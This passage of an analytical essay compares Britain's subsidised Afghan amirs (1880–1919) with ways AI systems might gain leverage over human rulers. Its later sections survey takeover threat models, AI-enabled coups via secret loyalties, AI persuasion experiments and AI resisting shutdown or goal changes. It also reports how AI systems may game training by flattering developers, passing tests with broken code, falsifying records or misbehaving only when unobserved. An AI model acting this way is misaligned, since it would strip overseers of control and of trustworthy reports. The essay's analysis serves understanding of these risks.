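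In separate work, Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke found that overthrowing another country's government rarely leads to better relations with that country or a meaningful fall in conflict, according to the Cato Institute's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*. Britain's 39 years of peace with the amirs were a better result than that, though not obviously better than the 36 years before the war.

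Other researchers focus on the paid ally. *Proxy Wars* (2019), edited by Eli Berman and David Lake, contains nine case studies, ranging from Denmark under Nazi occupation to El Salvador, Iraq and Yemen. They use principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about getting someone to act for you when his interests differ from yours. Berman and Lake find that local allies usually comply when the patron uses both rewards and punishments and fits them to the ally's domestic politics. When their interests diverge too far, the patron has to act directly or give up.

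The dealings of 1893, when the British used both, fit this well, as does Curzon's later failure with punishment alone. But most of the patrons in *Proxy Wars* wanted their allies to fight someone, and fighting is expensive and easy to fake. Britain mainly wanted the amir to avoid dealing with Russia. It could expect to hear about a Russian garrison in Herat even with poor sources at Kabul, and an amir who kept the Russians out was also protecting himself.

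On the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Proxy Wars Part 2 Opportunity and Risk in the Middle East* (2024), Berman said that American policymakers usually make the mistake of assuming an allied government shares their main objective, when its first concern may be its own survival. Lytton might have recognised this mistake. Yaqub's first concern in September 1879 was his unpaid army. Abdur Rahman's first concern was also survival, but the British payments directly helped him survive.

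David Lake's *Indirect Rule* (2024) studies American influence in the Caribbean and Central America, Western Europe and the Arab Middle East. It treats indirect rule as an alliance between a powerful state and a sympathetic group inside a weaker one, which adopts the policies its patron prefers in return for support. Lake finds indirect rule more likely when the patron has a lot at stake and governing the client costs little. Britain certainly had a lot at stake in India, and directing Afghan foreign policy cost little as long as Britain did not try to control other Afghan affairs.

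Lake also emphasises the drawbacks. Benjamin Fordham's review lists the expense of keeping the allied group in power and the danger that it will drag its patron into unwanted conflicts, as nearly happened to Britain over Panjdeh. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Understanding Proxy Warfare* adds another, citing Lake's argument that the more a client depends on his patron, the less able he is to make the local deals he needs. The Wali, for example, filled the district governorships with relatives and could not get landowners to pay him, while Abdur Rahman spent the same months writing to everyone who might support or oppose him.

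Recent commentary has mostly repeated the warnings about force. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, partly to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Jackson (2026) responded with *An Unlearned Lesson*, an essay on what he calls the sorry record of such operations in the Middle East. In *What We Could Learn from Regime Change Efforts in the Middle East*, Jackson and Anderson (2026) discuss five earlier attempts and stress that removing a leader may achieve little. Similarly, within a year of invading Afghanistan, Lytton had removed two amirs but still had nobody to govern Kabul.

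### Which conditions mattered

The best-supported condition for the subsidy's success is that the client could hold power by himself, with British money making it easier. Abdur Rahman and Habibullah met this condition, while Yaqub and the Wali did not, and the collapse of Yaqub and the Wali shows how it mattered. The condition is also consistent with Downes on imposed rulers and Lake on dependence. However, it limits what a patron can expect, because a ruler who can survive without help can refuse requests.

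The evidence is nearly as good for a second condition, that Britain asked little of the ruler and that he already half wanted what it asked for. Keeping British officers out of Kabul was part of asking little, though the example of the Indian princes shows that a patron can maintain residents where it has troops nearby and no competitor. The third condition was that Russia alarmed the amirs but did not try to buy their loyalty. Britain could encourage this through diplomacy and the threat of war, but could not secure it with money from the Indian budget.

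The money itself seems to have mattered most in the early 1880s, when Abdur Rahman had to defeat rivals and pay an army. By 1901 the British could stop paying for more than three years without Habibullah turning to Russia.

The war weakened Afghanistan, brought Abdur Rahman home and gave Britain a province to offer him. These were real advantages in 1880, but they do not prove that Britain needed to invade to get a promise about foreign policy. Britain never properly tried the cheaper course of offering Sher Ali a firm guarantee and no longer asking him to accept British officers. Northbrook had advised against pressing him to accept them before Lytton took over.

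## What the Afghan case suggests about AI gaining leverage without ruling

For 39 years after 1880, Britain had some say in Afghan policy without governing the country. AI systems might also gain influence over human rulers who keep their offices, as the amirs did. Researchers who worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems come to hold decisive power over humanity against its will or without its informed consent, mostly discuss a seizure of power instead.

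No author seems to have drawn on the Second Anglo-Afghan War or the subsidised amirs to discuss AI, so the comparison here is an inference. A single nineteenth-century case cannot show how likely any outcome is, but it can help identify the conditions under which this kind of influence works.

### Other empires as precedents

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws on other conquests to discuss AI, describing three small European forces that defeated much larger states. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital through him. When he finally captured the city in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers and later governed through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese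 soldiers, took ports that controlled the trade of the Indian Ocean and left the inland empires alone.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can occasionally take over a large region. He suggested that an AI takeover might start as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers would win, but by then the AIs would be the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down everyone else.

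Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian. After readers stressed the role of disease, he added that such conquests might require a time of chaos, then withdrew this after reading three long books on the subject. A bigger problem is that all three of the invaders he discusses won. The British took Kabul twice, with better weapons than the Afghans and far more men than Cortés, but could not govern the country either time. Cortés found tens of thousands of allies who resented the Aztecs, while the Hazaras and Kizilbash who helped Roberts were too few to hold Afghanistan for him. The Afghan case therefore supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on local allies more than his conclusion about small forces.

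The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a similar comparison using the East India Company. *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025) discusses how advanced AI could change global power. In CEOInterviews' transcript *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, Patel worried more that AI would play people off against each other than that people would fail to do this to AI systems. He recalled how the Company had set Indian provinces against one another until it controlled India.

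An amir had two possible patrons, Britain and Russia, and could play them against each other, as Lee-Warner complained. In India, the East India Company had many rulers to choose from and could do the same to them. With AI, there are many human groups and several suppliers, so either side might exploit the other's divisions. The outcome would depend partly on whether people or AI systems found it easier to act together, and Kokotajlo expected AI systems to be good at that even while competing.

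Other writers apply the Company's history to technology firms. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, Allison Stanger compared its gradual colonisation of India with the rapid entry of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, into American public life. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes an "AI Raj" of private companies taking on public functions. These comparisons concern people who own AI and leave open whether AI systems could acquire leverage of their own.

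### Power over and power to

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the philosopher Adam Bales, distinguishes "power over" from "power to". A person has power over others if he can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. When someone gains illegitimate power over another person, the other person loses by it, but both can gain "power to". For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and leave everyone else healthier.

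British money and rifles increased Abdur Rahman's power to govern Afghanistan. In return, Britain gained some power over his dealings with other states, but not much, since he and his son rarely followed British advice when they had strong reasons to refuse it.

The same test can separate leverage from usefulness. An AI system rules directly if its decisions take effect without anyone's agreement. It has leverage if people still make the decisions but it can change what they decide through what it supplies, withholds or tells them. An AI system that only helps a minister do what she already intended neither rules nor has leverage.

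One objection is that the amir agreed to the bargain and gained from it. Bales accepts that power over someone can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their good. For harder cases, he discusses two standards. Under the first, power over a person is domination unless the holder uses it for that person's benefit. Under the second, it is not domination if the person does benefit, even if the holder has other aims. Britain acted to defend India, so the Afghan bargain fails the first standard, but it may meet the second with respect to the amir.

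The amir's subjects had no say in his arrangement with Britain, and the Hazaras among them suffered from an army that British money helped to pay. A minister or chief executive might likewise accept an arrangement with AI that suited him and harmed the people under him.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could lose that influence and still live comfortably. Something like this happened to Habibullah in 1907, when Britain and Russia settled his country's position without consulting him but left him his throne and subsidy.

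Bales also explains why an AI system might prefer bargaining to conquest. People would resist force with whatever AI they still controlled, and might find allies among other AI systems. Trade could let the system benefit from human work and make people less of a threat. This reasoning holds only if the system is strong enough to have power over people but still has a use for their work or a reason to fear them. Bales calls this range a "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. Britain was in roughly that position in 1880, when it could occupy Kabul but needed an Afghan to govern it.

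### Depending on AI

An AI system would have little need to replace human rulers if they could not manage without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence step by step as institutions come to rely on AI instead of human work. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need human workers, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

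If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and governments that depended on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent their citizens. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that did not. All of this could happen without any AI system planning it or seeking power.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares governments funded mostly by AI to states that live on oil revenue. It exaggerates in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its point about incentives does not depend on that claim. Abdur Rahman still had to tax his subjects, but even his modest subsidy made it easier to do without the Indian merchants. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI could neglect far more people.

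The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), described a world in which this dependence comes before anything goes wrong. AI systems run factories and data centres, write most computer code, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. People in these fields rely on AI for advice and to understand what is happening. Christiano did not think this was bad in itself, and expected it even in the futures he hoped for. But he argued that if the AI systems in such a world all came to want to disempower people, they would probably succeed.

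In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should willingly step aside and let AI make decisions (Mills, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

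Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with him.

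All four men publicly opposed rule by AI, but this offers limited reassurance because no amir agreed to British rule either. Castro distinguishes whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work and decision-making. AI could gain leverage through the second. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026, so that part of Christiano's picture has already come about at one leading company.

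### The client's own power

The British subsidy worked best with rulers who could have held power without it. People in late 2026 would therefore make very good clients for an AI system, because their governments and companies have legal authority, money and staff who follow instructions. An AI system that influenced a finance minister would get the use of a working ministry, whereas Roberts had to assemble a government at Kabul. But a minister with a working ministry can also refuse, as Habibullah did in 1905 and 1907.

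People in power might become less independent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that political and military leaders could replace their human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then need no human supporters to seize power. AI developers could also build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup.

A leader who relied on AI in this way would be as dependent on outsiders as the Wali of Kandahar was, but machines would not mutiny over pay as Yaqub's regiments did. Kulveit and colleagues similarly point out that even the most brutal past states relied on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. The Afghan evidence that weak clients soon fall may therefore not apply to a client whose soldiers and officials are AI systems. Whoever controlled those systems could keep him in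 office even if his subjects hated him.

### Small demands

Like Britain after 1880, an AI system might need to ask for very little. Bales points out that to stop people from threatening it, a system might only have to restrict their access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* lists other limited aims, including interfering with attempts to shut a system down or change its goals. It also argues that the choice to seek power is much more complicated for an AI system that could not take over the world easily.

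A concession of this kind could look like ordinary administration. A company might let an AI system keep running during a security review, or give it access to the records that people use to check its work. Employees would have little reason to object, and the company would get its results sooner. In late 2026 people make many such choices for convenience, without any AI system having bargained for them, and these choices count as leverage only if the system can steer them.

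How long the demands stayed small would depend on the system's goals. Bales distinguishes narrow goals, such as advising on one share purchase within a minute, from broad ones, such as making as much money as possible without limit. A system with a broad goal would have a reason to keep asking for more, as the British did with the Indian princes.

### Influence that people do not see

Abdur Rahman's subjects rarely saw a British official. AI is already much more visible, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. But they might not notice which way a chatbot is pushing them. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 measured how well AI persuades people, openly in the first set and mostly in secret in the second.

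*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

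| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence compared with the control group, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

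AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. When it had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and participants could hardly tell the true ones from the false. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

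Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They recruited registered voters in three American states, gave them four weeks to get used to a purpose-built chatbot, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

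Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points, while hidden persuasion shifted them by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. The chatbot had few chances to raise the subject, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic topics. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden-persuasion group also found their chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

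These results count against the fear that AI could sway a whole population without being noticed. Velez and colleagues note that they deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and that training a model to persuade could have a larger effect. But a more forceful chatbot would also be easier to detect.

The British had very little information about events in Kabul, but an AI system may have far more about its users. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants who already used another AI model brought a document in which that model described their preferences. The chatbot therefore had a good deal of information about many of the people it failed to persuade. The researchers did not compare it with a less informed chatbot, so they could not measure how much such information helps.

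Influence over a ruler also differs from influence over voters. Britain had to persuade only the amir, and he expected British advice on foreign affairs. An official who asks an AI system every day about a matter she is deciding gives it a chance to influence her each time. If she signs the order the same afternoon, it would not matter that the effect fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that an AI system could influence its auditors. Neither team tested officials or auditors at work.

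### Suppliers and rivals

Abdur Rahman had no convenient alternative to Britain. Users of AI in late 2026 are much freer to switch. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found them all persuasive. Velez and colleagues ran their chatbot on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and on a version of Claude. A user can move between such models and bring along a summary of their preferences.

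The strongest objection to the comparison is that a supplier who pushed its customers too hard would lose them to a rival. *All Watched Over* (2026) favors preserving this competition, arguing that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

Rivalry between Britain and Russia gave the amirs limited protection, and competing AI suppliers could agree on terms as the two empires did in 1907. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for.

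Having a choice of suppliers also doesn't make people less dependent on AI in general. An amir who turned from Britain to Russia would still have needed foreign rifles. Christiano was most concerned about many AI systems failing at once, which could happen if developers had trained them in similar ways. A company that replaced one model with another would then still have the same problem.

### Force and the way out

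Britain kept the threat of force in reserve, and this is the condition that AI systems are furthest from meeting in late 2026. Armies use them, but they have no armed forces of their own. In 2023 Christiano thought that people would probably have been all right if every AI system built with the methods of the time had turned on them at once. He expected this to become less true as more of the world came to run on AI.

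But an AI system could have leverage without an army. Britain got its way in 1893 mainly through arms shipments and money. An AI system that ran a country's payments or power supply could do great harm by stopping, or could make people fear that it would.

The Afghans ended British control of their foreign policy in 1919, using their own government and army. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing tasks to AI is not permanent disempowerment while people keep real decision-making rights, possible replacements for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The Afghans had kept all of these. Most institutions probably still have them in 2026, though a company whose model writes nearly all its code would find it expensive to go back to human programmers.

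People would have to maintain these means of escape deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will replace those skills, possibly years before it does. Afghan soldiers could still fight when the subsidy stopped, but a government that had stopped training engineers could not quickly replace the AI systems that did their work.

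The two cases also differ in their weapons. A British rifle would fire for any Afghan who held it, but an AI system might not work against its maker, or against other AI systems, if its developers had given it secret loyalties or it had aims of its own. A country that had entrusted its defence to AI could therefore not count on using those systems to free itself.

Amanullah was also lucky that Britain had less use for control by 1919. Nothing suggests that control would become less useful to an AI system in the same way.

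### People as the distant patron

The comparison also works with people as the patron and the AI system as the client, and in late 2026 it may fit better that way. People supply AI systems with computing power, money and access to other machines and want work in return, but they cannot easily follow what the systems do. Lytton objected to protecting an amir whom Britain could not control, and much the same objection applies to AI systems that nobody can supervise.

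People may end up no better informed about AI systems than Britain was about Kabul. Christiano expected people to understand less and less of what these systems do and to judge them increasingly by results. Other AI systems would do most of the monitoring. If the monitors shared the faults of the systems they watched, relying on them would be rather like asking the amir's own officials whether he was loyal.

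Britain could manage with poor information because its main demand was fairly easy to check. People ask AI systems for much more, and often for things they cannot check. They could copy the British by giving AI only tasks whose results they can verify, but they would lose much of its value.

A patron can also come to need its client too much to discipline it, as Britain risked doing with the amir. The East India Company went further and gained influence over the Parliament that was supposed to control it. The historian William Dalrymple, who compares the Company with today's technology firms, says about 40 per cent of MPs owned its stock, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic already uses Claude to speed up the development of its next model, so restricting Claude would slow that work, even if Anthropic had doubts about Claude's conduct.

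Christiano described how a client of this kind might mislead its patron. Developers often train an AI system by rewarding it when they like the results of its actions. The system could earn the reward by flattering them, writing code that passes their tests but does not work properly, or falsifying the records they check for errors. If they catch and penalize it, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave only where they will not notice. Christiano could not tell which was more likely, and the two would look the same in ordinary use.

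The British could learn little about the amirs from their cooperation, because cooperating usually suited the amirs anyway. AI developers face the same difficulty, but unlike the British, they can copy a system, put each copy in a situation where it would gain from misconduct, and retrain the system if a copy fails. These tests are useful only as long as the system cannot tell which misconduct the developers would detect.
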